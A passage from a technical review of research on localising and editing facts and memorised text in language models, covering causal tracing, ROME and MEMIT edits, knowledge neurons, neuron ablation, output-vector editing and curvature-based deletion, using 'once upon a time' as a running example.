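| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME did far better than editing the few neurons that Dai and colleagues' attribution method selects. This is some evidence that those neurons don't control the fact, although the two methods also change the weights in different ways.

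The researchers also edited at other layers and tokens. Edits generalised best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18, close to the tracing peak at layer 15. They took this to confirm that they had found where the model stores facts. But they also conjectured that any of the middle feed-forward layers could store any fact equally well. If so, an edit in layer 18 should succeed even if the model had originally stored the fact in layer 12.

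### How little of an edit's success tracing explains

Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether tracing identifies the best layer to edit for an individual fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. For many of them, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit. MEMIT spreads its changes over several layers and can insert thousands of facts.

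The researchers used ROME to edit each fact in nine layers and measured how much the edit raised the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the possible rise. They then calculated how much of the variance in this score they could predict from the choice of layer and from the fact's tracing effect at that layer.

| Predictor | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
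| Both | 94.8% |

At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, tracing effect and edit success had a slightly negative correlation (−0.13). Edits did not work better at a layer where tracing indicated that the association was stored.

The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks, because ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last. Most of the variance therefore probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the rest. Since nearly all the edits succeeded, there was little difference in success for tracing to explain. But the result doesn't depend on this ceiling effect. Hase and colleagues also scored paraphrases and similar subjects, tried MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, and changed the goal of the edit. With these other methods and goals included, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more for tracing to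 explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

One alternative goal was to erase the fact by lowering the probability of the right answer. Location should matter more for erasing a fact than for adding a new answer, but tracing was no more useful for it. These were short facts, not the memorised passages that other researchers have tried to delete. Tracing helped most when the researchers trained the model to give the right answer despite noise added to the subject, which is nearly the situation that tracing creates.

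### Overriding an answer from another layer

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model stores in others. This can happen because every layer adds to the residual stream. Suppose that layer 12 gives "Seattle" a lead of 4 logits over "Paris", and that an edit in layer 6 makes that layer's output add 8 logits to "Paris" by the end of the model. If layer 12 still contributes its 4 logits to "Seattle", "Paris" wins by 4, even though the stored association is unchanged. ROME makes this outcome likely because it chooses v\* by running the rest of the model and adjusting the vector until the new answer wins, which compensates for whatever the later layers add.

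The edited layer must still be able to affect the answer. ROME changes the layer's output at the subject's last token, and attention must then carry the change to the end of the prompt. No attention follows the last feed-forward layer, which probably explains why editing there failed. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation leaves a puzzle, since swapping layers usually damages a model badly, and one would expect it to matter where information enters the residual stream.

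Wang and Veitch (2025) found a similar problem with attention heads in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B with an earlier method that selects the 16 heads, out of 1,024, whose activations best distinguish true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to the output of those heads made the model more truthful, while doing the same to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This looks like the random comparison that a claim of localisation needs.

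But the vectors came from the same activations used to choose the heads, which may have favoured the selected ones. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best possible edit for each set. Edits to the random heads then often worked as well as edits to the selected ones, and both came close to the result of training the output weights of all the heads. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five worked about as well, though none of the five had stood out in the original selection. Truthfulness is a much broader behaviour than recalling a word, and the experiment didn't involve feed-forward neurons. Still, it shows why a claim based on editing needs a comparison with equally large and well-optimised edits elsewhere.

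### Two number neurons, and edits that work in one direction

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) questioned whether the neurons and weights that researchers edit contain knowledge at all. They applied Dai and colleagues' attribution method to grammar, using sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", where "that" would be wrong. In BERT, the method found one neuron for singular "this" and "that" and another for plural "these" and "those". It identified the plural neuron for every pairing of a plural determiner with a noun. By Dai and colleagues' measures, grammatical patterns were about as localised as facts, and their neurons were in the same upper layers.

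Zeroing the plural neuron lowered the probability of "these" and "those", and also of "two", "both" and "several", which the researchers hadn't used to find the neuron. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which usually goes with a plural noun but can go with a singular one ("scattered rioting"). Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

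These changes seldom altered the model's prediction. In the most affected set of sentences, accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8%. Niu and colleagues also cite another group's tests on facts, in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in only 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. They infer that the rest of the model determines the final prediction.

That is a good argument against treating these particular neurons as the store, but a weaker one against localisation in general, because the method may have missed other neurons in a redundant group, as in case C.

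Niu and colleagues then tested ROME in two new ways. The symmetry test measures whether a model edited to give Rome as the capital of Canada also completes "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". The synonymy test changes a person's field of work in the model, for example from philosophy to linguistics, and measures whether the model then describes that person as a linguist.

| Relation edited | Test | GPT-2 XL: edit succeeded | GPT-2 XL: test passed | LLaMA-2 7B: edit succeeded | LLaMA-2 7B: test passed |
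|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field of work | Synonymy | 99.82% | 52.35% | 100% | 58.36% |
| Capital of | Symmetry | 96.37% | 23.71% | 100% | 33.40% |
| Capital | Symmetry | 99.79% | 25.17% | 100% | 33.64% |

After one edit, GPT-2 XL's output for a "toothache" was to see a lawyer, but its output for "tooth pain" was still to see a dentist. Another edit, which changed "are" to "is" after "The authors near the taxi drivers", affected other sentences about the authors but not sentences about pilots. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge.

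Meng and colleagues had already acknowledged that ROME's edits work in only one direction. In their view, the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the same statement in reverse, so changing both takes two edits. An edit could therefore fail a symmetry test even if each direction is stored in its own small, well-defined location. Such a failure limits what we can call knowledge, but it doesn't show how many neurons are involved.

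### The case for tracing, and editing studies from 2026

Hase and colleagues credit causal tracing with revealing the importance of the subject's last token, where ROME's edits also work better than at other tokens. They argue that tracing measures where the model carries information about the answer, while editing measures where a change can alter that answer. Niu and colleagues agree with the experimental result but object to the conclusion that understanding a model's mechanisms may not help to control it. They expect a fuller account, including attention, to make better edits possible.

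Some recent studies do find that tracing and editing agree. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models*, a 2026 study of models that process speech as well as text, found that edits were better and more specific at layers and word positions with larger tracing effects. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the rank correlation between tracing and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working well beyond the layers identified by tracing. Tracing, gradient attribution and knocking out feed-forward layers gave closely matching results in Dream, so a faulty trace doesn't easily explain the mismatch.

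These correlations compare layers, whereas Hase and colleagues compared individual facts. Tracing may therefore help choose a layer that suits a model without showing where that model stores a given fact. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) provide evidence for this reading in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*. They edited GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B with a variant of ROME, trying every layer for each fact, and compared each fact's best layer with the single layer that worked best overall. On CounterFact, using one layer for all facts lowered GPT-2 XL's accuracy on the edited prompts only from 1.000 to 0.987. The largest gaps were on WikiBio, a set of biographical texts, where GPT-2 XL's accuracy fell from 0.890 to 0.826.

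The best layers to edit differed between models but were largely the same across datasets. This suggests that some layers are good places to edit whatever the fact, but it reveals little about where the facts are. Layers chosen by tracing did better than random ones, but generally worse than layers chosen by a gradient method that Datta and colleagues propose. Even random layers averaged 0.82 to 0.96 accuracy on one dataset, depending on the model, so a successful edit is weak evidence that its layer is special.

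Other researchers still choose layers based on the knowledge they want to edit. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) edits the layer that responds most strongly to each fact, along with its two neighbours. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in GPT-J, tracing peaked in layers 2 to 4 for formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule, and in layers 13 to 15 for instances of the rule. Its method therefore edits two groups of layers.

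Traces can be unstable. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing the answer "Paris" for three prompts about the Eiffel Tower pointed to layers 12, 16 and 20. The prompts weren't exact paraphrases, and one, "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in", could just as well end with "France". But two much closer wordings for the Space Needle also pointed to different layers, 14 and 18. *Moir* (2026) reports that the trace's peak in a Qwen3 model moved from layer 8 to 14 after the model was trained to follow instructions. The facts may have moved too, or the trace may partly reflect how the model processes a prompt. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) still uses tracing to choose layers 3 to 10 of Gemma 2 2B, but also compares eight ranges of layers by editing the same 1,000 facts in each.

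### Editing a fixed phrase

A search in October 2026 found no published edit of an idiom or stock phrase, though one may exist. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) extended tracing and MEMIT from facts to common-sense statements, and the edits by Niu and colleagues included verb agreement. Neither is the same as changing the last word of a memorised phrase.

Some of the objections to editing facts wouldn't apply to fixed phrases. "Once upon a time" has no inverse, and nobody would expect an edit to carry over to a synonym of "upon". Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store what they call token expression patterns. That term describes a fixed phrase fairly well, so their conclusion, if correct, makes it more plausible that these layers store phrases.

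However, ROME would need some changes to work on "Once upon a", which has no subject that comes before the rest of the prompt. ROME relies on such a subject so that tracing can separate recalling a fact from copying it to the end. If a researcher corrupts all three words, the last corrupted word is also the position where the model predicts "time", so restoring the final residual stream there brings back the whole answer, wherever the model retrieved it. Corrupting only "once" would be more informative, because "upon a" would stay intact.

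A researcher could then edit one layer so that "once upon a" leads to "hill", and check whether "twice upon a" and "sat upon a" now do too. If they do, the neurons' activations in that layer are probably too similar after the three prompts for the edit to separate them. If only "once upon a" changes, the layer's input distinguishes the full phrase from its last two words, even if the neurons that originally produced "time" are in another layer.

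## Deleting memorised text by removing or rewriting neurons

Deletion is a stricter test than editing, which can succeed without changing the original memory. After a deletion, the model must no longer produce the memorised passage, but it must still produce its other memorised passages and predict ordinary text as well as before. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) argue in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* that deleting a passage by switching neurons off requires finding the right neurons, while editing does not.

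Most of this research is on passages with continuations of 20 to 50 tokens, such as poems, licences and addresses. Fixed phrases differ from these passages in length and in how often they appear during training.

### Measuring whether a passage is gone

One measure is token accuracy, the share of a passage's tokens that the model ranks first when given the true text before each one. Other measures compare the original passage with what the model writes when given only the opening. Levenshtein distance counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, and BLEU measures the overlap of short token sequences, with a score of 1 for identical texts.

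The two kinds of measure can disagree. Suppose that after a deletion the model gets 47 of 48 tokens right and misses only the third. Its token accuracy is 98%, but when it writes freely, the wrong third token may lead it to a different sentence, and the passage never appears. A deletion that looks complete may therefore have changed only one prediction. With "once upon a", both kinds of measure test the same single prediction.

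Perplexity on ordinary text detects general harm from deleting a memorised passage, but it can miss the loss of a few other passages, so researchers should test those separately.

### Memories planted in known neurons

Nobody knows in advance which neurons store a naturally memorised passage, so it is hard to tell whether a search has found them. Chang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing which neurons would store each sentence. They used 156 sentences defining things that became known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, which came too late to be in their models' training data. For each sentence, they picked 0.1% or 1% of a model's neurons at random and trained only those neurons' output vectors until the model had memorised the sentence. They then measured how many of these neurons each of five methods could find.

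Two of the methods, Hard Concrete and Slimming, come from research on shrinking networks. They attach an adjustable gate to every neuron and train the gates to close as many neurons as possible while keeping the passage probable. Slimming often leaves gates half open, while Hard Concrete pushes them towards fully open or fully closed. Zero-Out removes neurons one at a time and measures how much less probable the passage becomes. The other two methods are integrated gradients and a ranking of neurons by their activation multiplied by the length of their output vector, which Haviv and colleagues used for idioms.

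When a sentence was stored in 0.1% of the neurons and a method could select 0.5% of all neurons, Hard Concrete found 68% to 94% of the neurons storing the sentence, depending on the model. Random selection would find 0.5% of them. When the sentence was stored in 1% of the neurons and the method could select 5%, Hard Concrete found 48% to 87%. Good methods can therefore find a memorised sentence stored in a small set of neurons, and they do so more easily when the set is smaller. But these sentences may be unusually easy to find, because the training forced each one into a few neurons while the rest of the model stayed fixed.

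### Removing neurons for naturally memorised passages

Chang and colleagues then applied the methods to passages that models had memorised in ordinary training. They collected 505 passages for each of two Pythia models and 105 for GPT-2 XL, including speeches, the signs of the zodiac and the MIT License. Each passage had a 32-token opening and a 48-token continuation that the model reproduced almost perfectly.

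For each passage, they set the top-ranked 0.1% or 0.5% of neurons to zero in every layer except the bottom one, where removals damaged all memorised passages alike. In GPT-2 XL, 0.5% is 32 neurons in each of 47 layers, or 1,504 in total. The table gives the results at 0.5%, with changes in token accuracy in percentage points. The second column comes from the planted sentences that occupied 0.1% of the neurons.

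| Method | Planted neurons found, GPT-2 XL | Target passage, GPT-2 XL | Other passages, GPT-2 XL | Target passage, Pythia 6.9B | Other passages, Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 68.0% | −57.1 | −4.8 | −57.7 | −14.7 |
| Slimming | 69.5% | −57.8 | −6.4 | −48.7 | −11.3 |
| Zero-Out | 31.9% | −46.1 | −4.8 | – | – |
| Integrated gradients | 29.7% | −40.8 | −3.4 | −32.3 | −4.9 |
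| Activation × output-vector length | 30.6% | −29.5 | −4.7 | −26.8 | −8.1 |
| Random | 0.5% | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

On both benchmarks, Chang and colleagues rank Hard Concrete slightly ahead of Slimming, followed by Zero-Out and integrated gradients. All five methods are far better than random choice, so the neurons they find matter for the passage. But even after the best removals, the model still predicted over 40% of the passage correctly. It may have guessed some of those tokens easily from the true preceding text, without having memorised them.

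The removals also damaged memorised text other than the target. In Pythia 6.9B, removing the neurons that Hard Concrete picked lowered accuracy on the other memorised passages by 14.7 points on average, although perplexity on ordinary text rose by only 0.52. In GPT-2 XL, deleting one postal address often damaged other addresses, and the researchers saw similar confusion among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues think the method may have picked neurons that the target didn't need, or the model may use the same neurons for related passages.

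They also tested whether a memorised passage is stored in a single layer. They used integrated gradients to select about 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL, either spread over 47 layers or all in one layer, and removed them. Spreading the removals damaged the target passage much more than concentrating them in one layer, except in layer 1, where concentrated removals also badly damaged other passages. They conclude that models store memorised information across many layers.

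That conclusion applies to whole passages and may not hold for individual words. Suppose each of a passage's 48 predictions depends on its own ten neurons, all in one layer, and that the layer varies from word to word. The passage would then depend on 480 neurons across many layers and look distributed, even though the prediction of each word is localised. To rule this out, a researcher would have to search for each word's neurons separately, such as those that predict "time" after "once upon a".

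Redundancy could also mislead the gate-based methods. They search for the smallest set of neurons that can produce the passage, while the deletion test requires all the neurons that could produce it. In case C, where ten neurons each supply the full lead, the gates could keep one neuron and close the other nine. Removing only that neuron would not delete the passage, because the other nine would still supply the lead.

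### Memorised paragraphs and one attention head

In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr and colleagues (2024) studied both attention and feed-forward weights in GPT-Neo 125M, a 12-layer model. They compared paragraphs the model could continue exactly for 50 tokens with paragraphs where it matched at most 10. For each part of the model, they recorded the largest gradient of the loss, which shows how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in that part's weights.

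The gradients for memorised paragraphs were spread over many layers and components, but more of them were in the lower layers than for other paragraphs. The attention head that stood out, head 2 in layer 1, attends mostly to rare words. Its attention to a paragraph's tokens had a correlation of −0.97 with their frequency, ranked from rarest to most frequent. Rare words also mattered to recall. In one paragraph, replacing the word "email", some 20 tokens before the continuation, with a random token made the model get 45 of the continuation's 50 tokens wrong. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may identify a paragraph by its rare words and use them to look up the rest.

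This evidence for the head comes from gradients and attention patterns, so it doesn't show that removing the head would delete the paragraphs. Stoehr and colleagues leave interventions on the model's activations to future work. If the head does help to recognise passages, it probably does so for many of them. In "once upon a", it would most likely use "upon" as the signal.

They tested deletion by training the model to make memorised continuations less likely while keeping its predictions for other paragraphs the same, changing only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. After ten training steps, this removed more of the memorised text and harmed other paragraphs less than changing every weight did. Changing a random 0.1% of weights failed.

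Weights with large gradients should, however, be expected to outperform random ones, because they are by definition the weights whose adjustment changes the loss fastest. Adjusting them can suppress a paragraph even if the model does not store it there. The paragraphs that the edit was meant to preserve were also ones the model had not memorised, so the test provides little evidence about harm to other memorised text.

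A model may not need to store every word of a passage. According to *Guess or Recall?* (2025), Huang, Yang and Potts found in 2024 that certain sequences in a passage's opening trigger the lower layers to encode some influential tokens of the continuation. The model then fills in the gaps with its general knowledge of language, though a phrase that meets the single-target criterion has no such gaps.

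### Rewriting a neuron's output vector

Switching a neuron off removes everything it does, including its contribution to other phrases. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) instead rewrite the neuron's output vector and leave its activation unchanged.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 after each of three prompts, and each unit of activation adds 1 to the logits of both "time" and "milk". The rewritten vector subtracts 1 from the logit of "time" and still adds 1 to the logit of "milk".

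| | "time" after "once upon a" | "milk" after "crying over spilt" | "time" after "for the first" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact neuron | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Activation set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output vector rewritten | −2 | +2 | −2 |

The rewritten neuron still makes "milk" more likely, which it couldn't do if it were zeroed. But it now makes "time" less likely wherever it is active, so the model is less likely to produce "for the first time" than if the neuron were off.

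In a real model, it isn't possible to change one token's score and leave all the others alone, because a vocabulary has many more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions. Hakimi and colleagues therefore compute the change that comes closest:

Δvᵢ = δ (UUᵀ)⁻¹ u_target

Here δ is the requested change in the neuron's score for the target, and U is the output matrix, with one column per token, after subtracting the average column. The target's score actually changes by cδ, where

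c = u_targetᵀ (UUᵀ)⁻¹ u_target

is a fraction between 0 and 1 that depends on the token. These fractions add up to the number of dimensions, so in a model with 4,096 dimensions and 50,000 tokens, the average is only about 0.08. To compensate, the researchers request a contribution with the opposite sign and 20 times the size. A neuron that added 1 logit to the target then adds 1 − 21c. At c = 0.2, that is −3.2 logits, while at c = 0.03, the neuron still adds 0.37.

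The results reflected this difference between tokens. When the researchers edited at a single position, all 28 passages with a typical c below 0.05 remained recoverable, compared with 43% of those with a typical c of at least 0.20.

The method first selects up to five layers whose output most favours the target token. In each layer, it takes the five neurons whose contributions are closest to the residual stream after that layer, and keeps only those whose output vectors rank the target among their 50 highest or 50 lowest tokens. For a longer passage, the method can repeat this selection at the positions that are expected to give the most suppression for the smallest change in weights.

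The main tests used 634 passages that OLMo-7B reproduced from memory, each with a 20-token continuation. After each edit, the researchers generated 21 continuations in different ways and counted the passage as recoverable if any scored at least 0.75 on BLEU. They also checked other contexts in which the model had correctly predicted the suppressed tokens. REVS, an earlier method, also edits output vectors.

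| Method | Average updates per passage | Passages still recoverable | Damage to the same tokens elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output Vector Editing, up to 5 updates | 4.99 | 24.5% | 19.3% |
| Output Vector Editing, up to 20 updates | 19.41 | 2.1% | 53.3% |
| REVS | 376.01 | 32.0% | 4.1% |

Five updates change at most five neurons, but this doesn't show that these passages depend on only about five neurons. The edits make neurons suppress the target, so they can block recall of a memory stored elsewhere, as can the negative ablation that Yona and colleagues used on entity cells. Hakimi and colleagues found that setting neurons to zero was much less effective. In their example, the opening of *Pride and Prejudice* ("It is a truth universally acknowledged, that a"), the model still produced the usual continuation with the neuron set to zero, but not after the edit. They claim only that the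 model no longer reproduces the text in their tests, not that the information is gone.

A single five-update edit changed scores on three benchmarks of general ability by less than 0.4 percentage points, so broad tests can easily miss the damage shown in the last column. Repeated edits did more harm. After 50 passages, perplexity had risen by 1.3 from 16.6. After 100, it had risen by 53 on average, with a range of 1.5 to 108 depending on the order of the edits. The advantage over REVS disappeared in the other three models (OLMo-1B, SmolLM-360M and Llama2-7B), where REVS left fewer passages recoverable.

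Output Vector Editing would probably work less well on "once upon a time". Much of its success comes from choosing among the positions in a passage, and editing only at the first suitable position left 64% of the passages recoverable. This phrase has only one target, "time", so there is no other position to choose. If the chosen neurons also promote "time" in other contexts, the edit would worsen the model's predictions there too.

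### Memories that reuse general computation

Shared neurons are a problem for deletion even if the search for the neurons that store a text is perfect. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small transformers on data that included some wrong answers, which the models could only memorise. One model saw 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of them wrong. For example, the data might give 3012 + 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485.

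The model first learned to add. At 4,000 training steps, it correctly answered even the sums that had wrong answers in the training data. It started to memorise those wrong answers only after 5,000 steps, and it still calculated the correct ones afterwards. One layer before the final layer, the logit lens gave the correct first digit for about half of these sums and the memorised digit for about 10%. At the final layer, those figures were about 0% and 100%.

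A second task used questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" When the researchers removed information about the mentor from the residual stream, the model became noticeably worse at giving the wrong answers it had memorised, even though recalling a memorised answer doesn't require identifying the mentor. Memorisation therefore seems to build on the ordinary reasoning steps.

Du and colleagues describe these memories as distributed, meaning that the model draws on several input tokens and intermediate results rather than looking the answer up with a single key. This doesn't establish how many neurons are involved. In the addition model, they trace memorisation to slight shifts in the activation patterns of upper-layer neurons that also take part in correct addition, so removing those neurons would harm addition as well.

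Unlike a wrong sum, which breaks the rule the model has learned, "once upon a time" fits English grammar. The phrase could therefore rely even more on general computation, such as neurons that promote nouns after "a", and need only a small extra increase in the score for "time".

### Confining memories during training

If ordinary training mixes memories with general ability, it may be easier to keep the two apart from the start. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) first split each feed-forward layer into memorisation neurons, trained only on repeated texts, and general neurons, trained on all the others. The model learned more slowly than a normal one, and removing the memorisation neurons increasingly harmed its predictions on new text. The general neurons had come to depend on the memorisation neurons, even though the two groups had learned from different texts.

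One method lets most neurons learn from all the training text and gives each repeated text an additional set of neurons, called "sinks", which are active only when the model trains on that text. Training on other texts partly erases what the shared neurons learned from a repeated text but leaves its sinks unchanged, so over many repetitions the sinks accumulate more of what is specific to that text. Switching off the sinks then deletes the memorised text.

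Ghosal and colleagues trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters in this way. Removing the sinks closed more than half, but not all, of the gap between the loss on repeated texts and the loss on unseen texts, so part of the memorisation stayed in the shared neurons. The models predicted new text as well as normally trained models. The experiment shows that a model can keep much of its memorised text in known neurons, but not that models do so without special training.

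The method would probably not isolate a fixed phrase, because it assigns neurons to whole texts and a phrase like "once upon a time" occurs in many of them. Training on each new story would reinforce the phrase in the shared neurons before it faded, so it would most likely remain after the sinks were removed.

### Separating memories by loss curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, separate memorised text from general ability after training, without looking for individual neurons. Their method uses the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move in a given direction. Each memorised passage has some directions of very sharp curvature, but these directions differ from passage to passage.

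If each of 100 texts has its own direction, with a curvature of 50 for that text and 0 for the other 99, each direction's curvature averages 0.5 over all the texts. A direction that all 100 texts use, with a curvature of 5 for each, averages 5. Averaging therefore makes the directions for memorised text look flatter than the general ones.

To estimate these averages in OLMo-2 7B, the researchers recorded the inputs to each feed-forward weight matrix and the gradients at its output over about 20 million tokens. They used the main directions of variation in each to split the matrix into components,

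W = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ

where vⱼ is a direction in the inputs, uᵢ is a direction in the gradients, and Cᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between them. A component's curvature is roughly the product of the variation along its two directions. The researchers kept the most curved components and discarded the rest.

In layer 22, memorised text activated the flattest half of the input directions 23% more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the most curved tenth 26% more strongly. Discarding flat components suppressed the targeted passages about as well as BalancedSubnet, an earlier deletion method, and suppressed far more untargeted memorised passages. The model could still reason logically and answer questions from a supplied text, but it got worse at recalling facts and doing arithmetic, so the flat components are evidently used for more than reciting passages.

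A memory could occupy a few components and still be spread across thousands of neurons, as with sparse autoencoder features. Merullo and colleagues think memorisation is hard to pinpoint and probably highly distributed.

### Whether repetition changes how a phrase is stored

The averaging argument implies that repetition across texts raises a direction's average curvature. If ten of the 100 texts used the same direction with a curvature of 50, its average would be 5, the same as for the general direction. A passage from one document would lie among the flat components, while a phrase from many documents would move towards the curved ones and be harder to delete without harming other text. This is an inference from the method, which could be tested by checking whether "once upon a time" survives when the flat components are discarded.

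Ghosal and colleagues trained a small model on 20,000 children's stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times. They compared it with a model whose repeated material contained random strings of tokens. Removing the neurons picked out by integrated gradients was highly effective at erasing the random strings, but less effective on the natural stories, where it also did more damage to the model's other predictions. Loss on the repeated stories fell at the same time as loss on new ones, whereas the addition model in *Reason to Rote* memorised its wrong answers only after it had learned to add.

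Both kinds of material appeared 128 times, so the contrast reflects how natural the text is, not how often it appears. The contrast still suggests caution about "once upon a time", which is very natural text. But if models cache very common patterns in individual neurons, as Geva and colleagues suggested, frequent repetition could make a phrase easier to find. The phrase could still be harder to remove cleanly if those neurons are also used for other text.

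Researchers could directly test the separate effects of repetition and varied context by training otherwise identical models on data that contains an invented phrase 10, 1,000 or 100,000 times. For half of the models, the phrase would appear in one repeated document, and for the other half, in many different documents. The researchers would then count the neurons each model needs to complete the phrase and measure the damage from removing them.
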